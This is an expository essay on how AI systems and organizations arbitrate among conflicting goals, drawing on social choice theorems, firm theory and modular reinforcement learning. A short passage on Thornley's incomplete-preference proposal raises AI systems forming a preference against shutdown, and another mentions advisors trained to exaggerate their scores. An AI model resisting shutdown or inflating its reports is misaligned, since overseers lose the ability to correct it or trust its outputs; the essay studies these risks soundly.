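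The researchers tested the separate arbiter on a simulated bunny that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5-by-5 grid. The food module gets a reward of 1 for a meal and −0.1 for each step without one. The wolf module gets −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for each step without a meeting. The arbiter gets 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added up the modules' estimates settled at a lower score than before. The score of the agent with the separate arbiter did not decline.

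The exchange rates explain the result. In the original sum, a meal is worth 1.1 more than an uneventful step and meeting the wolf is worth 1.1 less, so one meal makes up for one meeting. After the change, a meal is still worth 1.1 more but a meeting is worth 11 less, so it takes ten meals. The rescaled agent was therefore pursuing a different objective, but its test score was the arbiter's own reward, under which one meal still makes up for one meeting. The arbiter's programmers, rather than the arbiter, had decided how to balance food against danger, although they had written that decision down in one place.

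An arbiter that always carries out some module's top-ranked action can't choose a compromise that no module ranks first, such as plan B, although it can alternate between modules over time. If the arbiter's choice depends on the state of the whole game, it has to learn what to do in 15,625 states, while each module deals with only 625. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Anand and colleagues, addresses the same problem of combining separately written modules in systems that use deep learning.

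### What comparable scales cost

The main reply to these results is that designers can give an arbiter more than rankings. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) notes that Arrow's theorem depends on two features of elections that AI systems may not share: no one can compare how strongly different voters hold their preferences, and the voting method has to give people a reason to vote honestly.

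Doyle and Wellman set out the requirements for this escape in 1991. The arbiter needs to know how far apart each advisor scores its options, and how one advisor's scores compare with another's. Knowing only the gaps doesn't help. Knowing only which advisor is worse off permits rules that are almost dictatorial, such as the lowest-score rule, which always defers to the worst-off advisor. With both kinds of information, the arbiter can use a weighted sum.

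The reply is correct, but someone then has to supply the scales. Doyle and Wellman suspected that designers would find the numbers too precise and too burdensome to specify, and that people often have no clear intuition about how to compare criteria. The parts also become harder to build separately. In Simpkins and Isbell's example, a programmer who writes the food module can't choose its rewards without knowing the scale of the wolf module's rewards.

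Even a well-chosen exchange rate can fail when circumstances change. Eckersley's example is a planner that weighs both total and average well-being. Suppose it adds the total to 100 times the average. In a population of 100, the two terms are equal. In a population of a million, the total counts for 10,000 times as much, so the average has almost no effect on the planner's decisions. The same could happen to a delivery system that adds the number of parcels delivered to a multiple of the average customer rating. As the business grew, ratings would gradually stop affecting the system's decisions, even if nobody changed the formula.

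Some conflicts remain even when the scales are comparable. Eckersley draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that any complete ranking of possible populations violates at least one of several principles that many people find compelling. He suggests that high-stakes systems should leave some comparisons open, but proves that leaving only one open is never enough to break a cycle. Suppose majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. If a system keeps the first two preferences and declares P and R incomparable, those two preferences still imply that P is better than R, so the system must leave at least two of the three comparisons open.

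The system must still decide what to do when it faces an open comparison. Eckersley's suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and he concedes that none is ideal. The option a designer picks becomes part of the arbitration rule.

### Advisors with their own domains

Many systems give each advisor the final say over its own part of the machine. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this arrangement can also produce a cycle.

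Suppose that two drones are available for a night delivery. The safety advisor controls drone 1 and the cost advisor controls drone 2. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Safety's rank | Cost's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Drone 1 makes the delivery | 2 | 1 |
| Y | Drone 2 makes the delivery | 3 | 2 |
| Z | Neither drone flies | 1 | 3 |

The safety advisor prefers no flight (Z), but if there is one, it prefers drone 1 (X) to drone 2 (Y) because drone 1 has better sensors. The cost advisor prefers either flight to none, and prefers drone 1 because it uses less power. Safety decides whether drone 1 flies, so it chooses Z over X. Cost decides whether drone 2 flies, so it chooses Y over Z. Both advisors prefer X to Y. The system therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

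Sen's theorem states that a rule that works for any set of rankings can't simultaneously respect unanimous preferences, avoid cycles and give each of two advisors the final say over at least one pair of options. This holds even if the pairs don't overlap. In Doyle and Wellman's version with four options, one advisor decides between options 1 and 2, and the other decides between options 3 and 4. If the first advisor prefers 1 to 2, the second prefers 3 to 4, and both prefer 2 to 3 and 4 to 1, the resulting preferences form a cycle.

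Comparable scales offer a way around Arrow's theorem, but they don't solve this problem by themselves. An advisor with the final say can still choose an option regardless of how much it sets back the other advisors' goals, even if the arbiter has an exact measure of the loss.

The philosopher Robert Nozick and others objected that Sen had misdescribed what a right is. On their view, a right lets its holder settle one feature of the world, such as whether drone 1 flies, but doesn't dictate how society ranks whole outcomes. This description suits machines well and removes the cycle, but the result may still be bad. If each advisor follows its own preferences, the safety advisor keeps drone 1 on the ground, the cost advisor sends out drone 2, and the system gets Y, although both advisors would prefer X. A safety advisor that could predict the cost advisor's move would send drone 1 itself, but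 single-goal advisors often have no model of each other, so a designer can't count on that. Someone trying to infer the system's objective from the choice of Y would find no positive weights on safety and cost that explain it.

### Hierarchies

The political scientists Thomas Hammond and Gary Miller applied Sen's result to bureaucracies in 1985. They argued that an organization that gives several specialists authority over their own areas can't guarantee decisions that are both efficient and free of cycles. Miller developed the argument for firms in *Managerial Dilemmas* (1992). Its chapter *Horizontal dilemmas* quotes the political scientist John Aldrich, who wrote that if individuals have any discretion, "we must either give up Pareto optimality or acyclicity." A dictator would resolve the conflict in theory, but the chapter explains that this often fails in practice because no one person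 knows enough to direct everyone else in a firm. Managers therefore have to rely on specialists, who gain power from their expertise.

In *Managerial Dilemmas*, authority is divided between just one boss and one worker. The boss sets a rate of pay per piece, and the worker chooses how hard to work. If higher pay leads to more effort, the outcome is either inefficient or unstable.

This argument is weaker when a program can read every advisor's scores and control every part of the machine, because it then does not need to delegate. It is stronger when different companies supply the parts, or when a manager agent sees only what specialist agents choose to report.

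In 1989, Hammond and Paul Thomas argued that no hierarchy is neutral, because its structure affects what it decides. Suppose nine advisors must choose between two plans, and five favor the first. They belong to three departments of three, and each department reports its majority's choice to an arbiter, which follows the majority of departments. If the departments contain three, two and zero supporters of the first plan, that plan wins by two departments to one. If the same advisors, with the same preferences, are regrouped so that the departments contain three, one and one, the second plan wins by two to one. Without departments, the first plan would win five to four, but with three or more plans, the arbiter would again need an agenda or some other way to deal with cycles.

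In *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, Jo and Rothenberg (2014) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of delegation, in which an agency's structure affects its policies even when its staff stay the same. Controlling subordinates takes effort, so the head of the agency controls them only partly. The model also undermines the *ally principle*, the idea that politicians should delegate more to an agency when its goals are closer to their own. For a team of AI agents, this suggests that choosing a manager with the right goals may not be enough if the manager can't fully control the agents below it.

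### Committees with vetoes

A veto rule avoids cycles by changing course only when no advisor objects. It has a different weakness, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth illustrates in *Why Not Subagents?* with two people, John and David, who share a pizza. They value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | David | John | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
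| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Someone sometimes offers to swap John and David's current pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. They would swap mushroom for pepperoni. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom or pepperoni to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to either of those.

The pair therefore have *incomplete preferences*, since they have no preference between some options but don't value those options equally. If they valued anchovy the same as both mushroom and pepperoni, they would also value mushroom and pepperoni equally. Both people prefer pepperoni, so no utility function fits these choices.

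The order of offers matters under vetoes too, but in the opposite way to majority voting, because the first acceptable plan tends to stay. If John and David start with cheese, they keep whichever of anchovy and pepperoni they are offered first. In the first example, a veto system would stick with whichever of plans A, B and C it already had, because every change makes things worse for at least one advisor. Whoever chooses the starting plan then has more influence than any advisor.

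Wentworth had earlier argued that such committees are stable. Because their preferences contain no cycles, nobody can exploit them as the dealer exploited the stamp collector. He also argued that any system with incomplete preferences and no cycles could be modeled as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Financial markets were his main example. This second claim is about behavior, so it doesn't show that such a system contains separate members. A single program could lack a preference between two options because no one trained it to compare them.

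He later concluded that committees like this have a reason to change. John could agree not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy if David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, these swaps turn some mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which both prefer. The deal could be unfair to David if there are many more offers of pepperoni than of anchovy, so the agreement can use chance to balance the two kinds of swap.

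Suppose John's concession would turn mushroom into anchovy 10% of the time, while David's would turn anchovy into pepperoni 20% of the time. They could agree that John's concession always applies and toss a coin once to decide whether David's does. Ignoring any further swaps, anchovy is then as likely as before, mushroom 10 percentage points less likely, and pepperoni 10 points more likely. Each person gains 0.1 units of utility on average.

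If David's concession applies, the pair now rank the toppings in the order sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. This matches the order of their total scores, though neither person holds this ranking. If the coin falls the other way, pepperoni and anchovy share second place. In both cases, a single utility function fits the pair's choices. Wentworth argues that a similar deal can improve any committee's prospects whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. When no such trio remains, the options fall into an ordered list of tiers, which a utility function can represent. A deal of this kind between two advisors could produce a hidden objective in the sense used here.

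The essay lists several weaknesses in this argument. The members agree to the deal because they care about later swaps, yet they judge each swap only by the pizza in front of them. If they also looked ahead when judging swaps, the value of each topping would depend on how much time remained and what they had learned about future offers, so they would need to agree on a policy for changing circumstances. They might also disagree about which offers are likely. There might then be no pair of probabilities that satisfies both members, although Wentworth suggests that bets or insurance could help. Finally, bargaining could fail to produce any agreement.

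The deal also depends on the expected mix of offers. If that mix changes, the old probabilities no longer make the deal fair, and the members may want to renegotiate. The committee would therefore have a single objective only while its environment stayed the same or its members could hold each other to the old terms. In the pizza example, the coin toss could also give two identical committees different rankings.

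For most AI systems, the biggest question is who would make the deal, since a fixed safety check can't negotiate with a route planner. Wentworth points out that a designer, evolution or a training process could instead adjust the members' preferences in advance. Training that rewards the whole system's results might favor advisors that yield in the right cases, but training each advisor only on its own goal would not reward yielding.

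The answer matters for the philosopher Elliot Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. A system with no preference between staying on and being shut down would have no reason to give anything up to prevent shutdown. If training or self-modification tends to complete a system's preferences, as Wentworth's argument implies, designers would need some way to keep it from forming a preference about shutdown.

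## What studies of firms show about conflicting goals

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March described a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers and others who bargain over the firm's goals. They rejected economists' traditional treatment of a firm as a single agent with one objective, profit. The bargaining typically leaves the firm with separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. They wrote, "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," in a passage that the economist Robert Gibbons quotes in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019).

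The bargaining works through *side payments*, whatever one member gives another in return for support. Money is one kind, but Cyert and March thought promises about policy mattered more. In Gibbons's example, the dean of a business school wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favor strategy and organizations over finance and accounting. The promise rewards the dean's supporters and also changes what the school does. If the next dean needs a different majority, the school will acquire new commitments, and nobody has to check that they fit the old ones. According to Augier's *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, Cyert and March concluded that such bargaining need not produce consistent goals.

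### How a firm contains conflict

A firm can operate for decades without settling how much of one goal to give up for another. Cyert and March called this *quasi-resolution of conflict* and identified several habits that make it possible.

One way firms handle conflicting goals is to let each department solve its own problem. Sales promises delivery dates and production schedules the machines, and neither has to consider the whole firm. People in these departments may not notice that their goals conflict. *Attention and organizations*, by Jonaityte and Warglien, describes a 1958 study in which executives looking at a business situation saw mainly the aspects that related to their own department's goals.

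Firms also tend to set targets instead of maximizing. Herbert Simon, whose work inspired much of Cyert and March's, called this *satisficing*. A sales department that wants no more than 20 late orders a month stops asking for overtime once it meets that target, while one that wants as few as possible always has a reason to ask for more. Stopping at the target leaves room for other departments to meet theirs.

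More than one plan can still meet every target. Suppose a system choosing among the plans in the first example accepts the first one it finds that scores at least 4 on every goal. Plans A and C fail, while B (5, 6, 5) and D (8, 5, 4) pass, so the system picks whichever of B and D it examines first. If it always searches in the same order, and takes the first plan on the list when none qualifies, its choices fit a single ranking that puts the acceptable plans first, in search order, followed by the unacceptable ones in the same order. The order of a list in a file would then be part of the system's effective objective. If the search order varies from day to day, no single ranking fits.

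The targets also change, because managers often compare results with the firm's own past or with its rivals, and the two comparisons can disagree. A firm with 18 late orders this month, down from 22 a year ago, has improved but is still doing worse than competitors with 15. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organizations, such mixed feedback can lead to long arguments about whether there is a problem, and some managers settle the matter by choosing the more flattering interpretation.

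A firm can also attend to its goals one at a time. In Jonaityte and Warglien's example, a firm under pressure to "smooth production" and "satisfy consumers" deals with production first and customers afterwards. Because nobody considers the two demands together, nobody has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

Finally, spare resources absorb much of the remaining conflict. Cyert and March defined *organizational slack* as the difference between a firm's total resources and the payments it must make to keep its members in the coalition. Unnecessarily generous dividends, wages and discounts are forms of slack. A firm with plenty of slack can satisfy several departments at once, and can cut back in a bad year without losing members.

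### A factory with two targets

Suppose a pump factory chooses between two schedules each month. The production department wants at most 100 hours of overtime, and the sales department wants at most 20 late orders. The manager keeps the current schedule if it meets both targets. Otherwise, the manager switches to the schedule that does better on the target the factory just missed.

| Schedule | Overtime hours | Late orders | Missed target | Next month's schedule |
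|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 90 | 25 | Late orders | Rush |
| Rush | 120 | 15 | Overtime | Level |

The factory alternates between the two schedules forever. When it switches to the rush schedule, it accepts 30 more hours of overtime to avoid 10 late orders, so an observer would conclude that avoiding a late order is worth at least three hours of overtime. A month later it accepts 10 more late orders to save 30 hours, which suggests that avoiding one is worth at most three hours. Both conclusions can be true only if avoiding a late order is worth exactly three hours, which would make the manager indifferent between the schedules. But indifference can't explain why the factory switches every month.

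Someone who saw only the annual accounts would see averages of 105 hours of overtime and 20 late orders a month. These look like the result of a steady compromise, but neither schedule produces those numbers.

Now suppose the factory gains some slack. If it keeps spare pumps in a warehouse, each schedule produces 10 fewer late orders. The level schedule then meets both targets, with 90 hours of overtime and 15 late orders, so the factory chooses it. If the factory instead hires extra workers, each schedule needs 25 fewer hours of overtime. The rush schedule then meets both targets, with 95 hours of overtime and 15 late orders, so the factory chooses that one.

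Paying for either the warehouse or the extra workers ends the visible conflict, but an observer would infer opposite priorities from the two factories. The factory with the warehouse won't use 30 hours of overtime to avoid 10 late orders, while the factory with the extra workers makes that trade every month. Both have the same manager, targets and rule. Whoever decides where to put the slack therefore also settles the conflict between production and sales, perhaps without realizing it.

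Simon (1978) draws the general lesson in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that an economist can't always predict a firm's response from its circumstances alone. In the classical theory this is possible, because only one response maximizes profit. But a firm with slack may be far from any optimum, so its response also depends on how it makes decisions. Simon adds that in several behavioral theories firms can learn, and would approach maximum profit given long enough in an unchanging environment, but the environment usually changes first.

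### Rules that predict prices

Cyert and March tested their approach on one department of a large department store. They wrote down the rules the department used to set prices and turned them into a computer program. For standard goods, the program divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $9 would sell for $14.95. Cyert and March counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real price to the penny. The program correctly predicted 188 of 197 regular prices (95%), 56 of 58 sale prices (97%) and 140 of 159 markdowns (88%).

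Few economic models predict this precisely, but the researchers had learned the rules from the department they tested, and a rule about price endings leaves few prices to choose from. The result doesn't tell us whether the store had an objective. Dividing by 0.6 might have been just a habit, or the store might have learned over many years that this markup earned the most profit. To tell which, we would need to see what happened when conditions changed. If customers became more sensitive to price, a store that maximized profit would reduce its markup, while one that followed the habit would keep dividing by 0.6.

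Cyert and March also simulated a market with two competing firms. *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model* describes the program as arguably the first computational model to build ideas about organizations into a substantial theory. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* later used it to compare firms that were identical except for one routine. Separate experiments varied how strongly a firm reacted to pressure for more production, to a conflict between its goals when adjusting prices, and to a missed profit target. These small changes had complicated effects on prices, profits and market shares, and firms that reacted more strongly had higher costs. This supports Simon's point that the decision process matters, at least inside the model.

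The simulated market was consistent with five of eight well-known facts about industries with few competitors, and partly consistent with two more. How strongly this supports the theory depends on whether other theories would match the same facts. Simon discusses a similar problem in economics, where the fact that people buy less of something when its price rises had been treated as evidence that shoppers maximize utility. The economist Gary Becker showed that many other decision rules have the same effect. Suppose shoppers with $12 each spend a random share of it on apples, and the average share is half. They buy an average of six apples each at $1 apiece and three at $2, without maximizing anything.

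### Firms that pursue two goals

Researchers have since looked for evidence that real firms attend to their goals one at a time. Henrich Greve's 2008 study of insurance companies is a standard example. According to Jonaityte and Warglien, Greve found that firms may grow because they shift their attention to size once they have met their profit goals. Cyert and March would expect this pattern if profit comes first.

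Vibha Gaba and Greve (2019) studied how airlines change their fleets, a decision in which safety and profit conflict because replacing aircraft models with poor safety records is expensive. According to *Content and process*, Gaba and Greve found that low profitability makes airlines respond more strongly to safety problems. If airlines dealt with profit first and safety afterwards, low profitability should weaken that response. Their explanation is that falling short on both goals makes managers worry about survival, and safety then gets priority because an accident could destroy the company.

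Rowley and colleagues studied how firms respond to public ratings of their governance, such as how they run their boards, and found something closer to a fixed order of goals. Firms with both low profits and poor ratings were the least likely to adopt the practices that the ratings reward. This is compatible with the airline result if managers put the most threatening problem first, since a bad rating is embarrassing but rarely threatens a firm's survival.

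These studies show that a firm's exchange rate between two goals can change with its circumstances, but they don't show that the firm has no single objective. Suppose an accident would cost an airline $80 million. An airline with $200 million in reserves would survive it, while one with $50 million would not, so the same reduction in risk does more for the poorer airline's chance of survival. An airline whose stated goals were safety and profit, but whose hidden objective was survival alone, would therefore pay more attention to safety when it had less money, as Gaba and Greve found.

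Researchers could rule out a single objective only if they saw a firm make opposite choices from the same options, as the pump factory does, but real firms seldom face the same options twice. The research also covers few combinations of goals. Hu (2012), in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, noted that earlier empirical studies had looked at no more than two goals at a time. Later work by Hu and Richard Bettis examined safety, efficiency and reliability in the car industry. These goals depend on shared technology, so a change made for one can help or harm the others, which makes it hard for managers to tell which decision caused which result.

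### Rewarding only some of the goals

Adding goals can stop a firm from improving. Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal simulated organizations to study this in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (2009). When they imposed many weakly related performance measures on an organization, its members could no longer find changes that improved every measure, so the organization stopped changing. The problem was worse when members' tasks depended on one another.

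A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each proposed change is equally likely to help or harm each goal, independently of the others, and the organization accepts only changes that harm none. It accepts half of all proposals if it has one goal, one in eight if it has three, and about one in a thousand if it has ten. A committee whose members all have vetoes rejects most proposals for the same reason.

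Ethiraj and Levinthal found three ways to escape the freeze. The organization can pursue only some of its goals, give different goals to different units, or pursue different goals at different times. Each gives members an incomplete account of the organization's goals, yet leads to better results than asking them to consider every goal. The habits that Cyert and March described may therefore be useful even when people could in principle write down all the goals.

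The simulation gives a reason to simplify an organization's goals, but the omitted goals still matter. If only some goals are rewarded, the others improve only to the extent that they happen to move with the rewarded ones. For example, a designer who rewards speed and low cost because they are easy to measure may hope that safety will follow, even though nothing rewards it directly.

Evidence from real firms partly supports this. Tomasz Obloj and Metin Sengul (2020) studied French manufacturers and found that a firm was less likely to improve on a given goal when it pursued more goals at once. According to *Content and process*, this held for market share, costs and exports but not for revenue or profit margins, which presumably depend less on the other goals. The number of goals may therefore matter less than how much they interfere with each other.

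### The economists' reply

Many economists accept that firms behave as Cyert and March described but explain the behavior differently. In their view, a firm can look foolish even if everyone in it is sensible, because its members want different things and no contract can cover every situation. Gibbons argues that much of modern organizational economics therefore treats firms' behavior as *second-best*, meaning the best people can achieve given what their contracts leave out.

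Communication between departments is a good example. Suppose a sales department expects to sell 100 pumps but forecasts 120 to be sure of having enough. The production department knows this and cuts every forecast by a sixth, so it makes the right number, 100. Then a new head of sales correctly forecasts sales of 120. Production again makes 100, and 20 orders go unfilled. Each department acted reasonably given what it knew about the other. Cyert and March had anticipated this too, expecting departments to bias their reports to influence decisions and recipients to adjust for the bias. Gibbons credits them with foreshadowing economic models of strategic communication by a decade or more.

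Incentives can also produce the same behavior as attending to goals in turn. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer pays more for one task, the employee will move some attention away from others. Suppose the pump factory's manager earns a bonus for low overtime in odd months and for few late orders in even months. A manager who maximized the bonus would use the level schedule in odd months and the rush schedule in even ones, so the factory would alternate just as before. The production department could reveal the different cause by raising its overtime limit to 120 hours. A manager who responds to missed targets would then settle on the rush schedule, while one who responds to bonuses would continue to alternate.

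Field data often lack such a test. For example, workers evaluated at long intervals tend to make most of their effort just before each evaluation. Jonaityte and Warglien note that this could be a rational response to delayed rewards or a result of limited attention, and that we need more research to tell which.

Augier describes early work by Oliver Williamson, who studied with Cyert and March. In it, managers maximize their own utility, which includes things other than profit. If a firm's managers all wanted the same things and faced little competition, the firm would in effect have an objective, though not the one its owners intended.

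The reply shows that inconsistent behavior by a firm need not reflect confusion among its members, but it doesn't show that the firm itself has a single objective. Second-best outcomes can still violate the Pareto condition, since everyone in the forecasting example would have preferred 120 pumps. The economists add a different idea of how to fix the problem. Better information or more thinking time might help if the cause is limited attention, but if the cause is conflicting interests, people may use the extra information to manipulate each other more effectively. In a 2015 model by Michael Powell that Gibbons discusses, rules that restrict the flow of information can do more good than harm because they reduce lobbying.

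### Giving rival causes to rival advocates

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole take this reasoning further, arguing that an organization may benefit from creating conflict on purpose. They consider a decision between two opposing causes, such as expanding or shrinking a factory, with the option of changing nothing. Someone has to look for evidence on each side. The organization can't observe how hard people search, so it can only base their pay on its eventual decision.

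Suppose searching for evidence on one side costs the investigator $600 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of success, whatever happens on the other side. The organization acts on the evidence if it favors only one side, and does nothing if there is evidence on both sides or on neither.

An organization could pay a single investigator a bonus whenever it acts. Searching on one side gives the investigator a 40% chance of the bonus. Searching on both raises the chance only to 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence on one side can cancel evidence on the other, so the organization acts only when exactly one search succeeds. For the extra eight percentage points to be worth $600 to the investigator, the bonus has to be $7,500. The organization then pays an average of $3,600 for $1,200 worth of work.

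With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the organization acts on that advocate's side. An advocate who searches has a 24% chance of winning, so a bonus of $2,500 is enough to persuade them to search. The bonuses cost $1,200 in total on average, exactly the value of the work. If each search had a 60% chance of success, the case for advocates would be even stronger, because a second search would lower the single investigator's chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%, and no bonus of this kind could persuade that person to search on both sides.

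Dewatripont and Tirole's organization starts with a clear objective and a way to weigh the evidence on each side. It assigns the causes to separate advocates only to get more information. A system of advisors with the same structure could also have one objective, if its arbiter weighed their evidence correctly. Dividing the goals between advocates doesn't determine the weights, so a designer can't use this argument to avoid choosing an exchange rate between the goals.

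### What carries over to software

The habits that don't depend on human motives carry over most directly. Software advisors often solve separate problems, and engineers routinely give them thresholds, such as a maximum delay or a minimum battery charge. A scheduler that activates different programs as conditions change, like the one Cinemre and colleagues propose for mobile networks, handles goals in turn. Spare battery power, bandwidth or computing time can hide a conflict, as spare pumps do, until rising demand uses it up. Tests run only under light loads may therefore not reveal a system's priorities under heavy ones.

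In 1972, Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen published a well-known model of organizations with unclear goals and changing participants. In the model, problems, decision makers and opportunities for decisions arrive separately. Jonaityte and Warglien explain that people in this model often make a choice before anyone has attached a problem to it, or after the problem has moved to another choice. Similarly, a software arbiter could act before its slowest advisor has reported. If the safety check takes longest, the system would ignore safety most often when it was in a hurry, even if the formula gave safety a large weight.

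Other features of firms depend on people having interests outside the decision. A worker can quit, seek promotion or trade support on one issue for a favor on another. A route planner can do none of these things, so a designer doesn't need to pay it to stay in the coalition. Gibbons also quotes the management theorist Chester Barnard's advice that executives should not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Software advisors have no reason to obstruct an order. Much of what sustains conflict in a firm is therefore missing when one developer controls all the components.

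Incentives to distort advice can return when different companies supply the advisors, because the companies have contracts, careers and side payments even though their programs don't. A supplier might inflate its program's scores so that the arbiter chooses its actions more often, much as the sales department inflated its forecasts. Training can also unintentionally teach an advisor to exaggerate, for example if developers reward it whenever the arbiter follows its recommendation. The case for rival advocates also depends on how developers build the advisors. They can program a fixed search tool to look for evidence on both sides, but a learning agent that earns a reward only when the decision changes has the same weak incentive to do a second search as the human investigator. AI organizations fall between firms and ordinary software, since their agents can persuade or ignore one another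 but don't normally have salaries or careers.

A program's objectives are also easier to test than a firm's, because an engineer can often restore the program to an earlier state, offer it the same options again, and change one target or remove some slack to see whether its choice changes. Researchers who study airlines can't return an airline to an earlier position with a different bank balance.

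## Simulated agents that learn from single-goal advisors

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied arbitration by simulating agents made of several advisors. In the usual design, each advisor has its own reward and learns a *Q-value* for every action. The Q-value is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now. The arbiter adds the advisors' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

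After each step, an advisor updates its Q-value for the action just taken, using the reward it received plus the discounted value of the resulting situation. But that value depends on what the agent does next, which no single advisor controls. The designer has to build an assumption about later actions into each advisor's estimates, and the wrong assumption can stop the agent from achieving anything.

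### An agent that waits forever

Laroche and colleagues show this with an agent that can reach either of two goals, which ends the task, or wait a step and choose again. Suppose each goal is worth 1 to its own advisor and 0 to the other, the discount factor is 0.9, and each advisor estimates values as if it will control all later moves.

| Action | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
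| Reach goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each advisor assigns waiting a value of 0.9, an estimate that assumes the agent will reach that advisor's goal one step later. The arbiter therefore chooses to wait. The choice and the values are the same at the next step, so the agent waits forever and earns no reward.

The advisors use comparable scales and the same discount factor, and the arbiter's addition is correct. The trouble is that the two values of 0.9 describe futures that can't both happen, so no course of action is really worth 1.8. Reaching goal 1 would be better for the first advisor than waiting forever and no worse for the second, so the agent violates the strong form of the Pareto condition. No positive weights on the two rewards can explain its behavior. (Pitis's agent that always put off work had a different fault, unequal discount factors.)

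If the goals are worth r₁ and r₂ and the discount factor is γ, waiting appears to be worth γ(r₁ + r₂). The agent waits if this is more than either goal alone is worth, so γ must be greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of the two. The threshold is 0.5 for equal rewards and 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1. With ten equal goals, only one of which the agent can reach, it is 0.1.

With more actions and advisors, the agent prefers to stay where it is when

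max (w₁Q₁ + … + wₙQₙ) < γ(w₁ max Q₁ + … + wₙ max Qₙ)

where each "max" means the highest value over the available actions. The left side is the best total that any one action offers. The right side lets every advisor pick a different action, then discounts the total by one step. Laroche and colleagues call a situation that meets this condition an *attractor*.

Doyle and Wellman's hungry donkey starved because its two criteria never agreed, and choosing at random would have saved it. Random choice doesn't help here, because waiting scores higher than any other action. A penalty for wasting time helps only if it is large enough, which in the example means that each advisor loses more than 0.4 for every step of waiting. An agent in this trap may also wander among similar situations without ever completing a goal.

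Attractors can also appear when the agent could reach every goal in turn. Suppose it stands with a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Moving toward one fruit takes it farther from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the advisors' values sum to 2.36 for such a move and 2.43 for walking into the wall, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

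Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if every action is at least as good for every advisor as losing a turn. This condition can hold in scheduling, where each advisor is responsible for progress on one job, but it generally fails in navigation, because moving toward one destination can mean moving away from another.

### What advisors assume about later moves

Laroche and colleagues compare three assumptions about how later moves will be chosen. *Egocentric* planning assumes that the advisor will choose every later move. *Agnostic* planning assumes that later moves will be random. *Empathic* planning, a term they introduced, uses the arbiter's actual policy. In the two-goal example, reaching a goal is always worth 1, so the agent waits only if waiting appears to be worth more than 1.

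| Planning method | Value of waiting to advisor 1 | Value of waiting to advisor 2 | Sum | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | Wait |
| Agnostic | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | Reach a goal |
| Empathic, if the arbiter will choose goal 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | Reach a goal |

Agnostic planning has no attractors, because all the advisors evaluate the same random future. But it makes an agent too cautious near danger. On a narrow bridge where two of the four possible moves lead over the edge, a random walker has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving five moves. An agnostic advisor would therefore steer the agent away from the bridge, even though the arbiter could easily guide the agent straight across.

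The idea behind empathic planning appeared earlier in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003). The paper showed that adding advisors' values leads to the best overall policy if each advisor learns with Sarsa, which updates Q-values using the action the agent actually takes next. Adding leads to worse behavior if the advisors use Q-learning, which updates Q-values using the action that looks best to each advisor. Adding works with Sarsa because every advisor evaluates the same future, and the total reward from that future is the sum of the advisors' rewards.

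Sarsa also corrects the mistake in the waiting example. Suppose the agent starts with the false total of 1.8, and each update replaces the old estimate completely. As long as waiting leads only to more waiting, each update multiplies the total by 0.9. The sixth update lowers it from 1.06 to 0.96, and the agent then acts because reaching a goal looks better than waiting.

Laroche and colleagues prove that empathic planning reaches the best overall policy if every advisor observes the full state of the world. The proof doesn't apply when advisors observe only part of it, as many do. An advisor that observes only one fruit, for example, can only estimate what an arbiter with dozens of advisors will do.

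### Results in the Pac-Boy maze

The researchers tested the three methods in Pac-Boy, their Pac-Man variant. The player earns 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. Each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of holding a fruit, so a perfect player would average 37.5 points. The researchers assigned one advisor to each fruit and one to each ghost, about 40 at the start of a game. A fruit advisor needs to distinguish only 76 positions.

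With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the center of the maze and then moved only when a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple learner without separate advisors. Agnostic planning did better but rarely collected all the fruit. Empathic planning came close to the best possible score after 10 training rounds of 20,000 moves each, even though its advisors saw only part of the maze.

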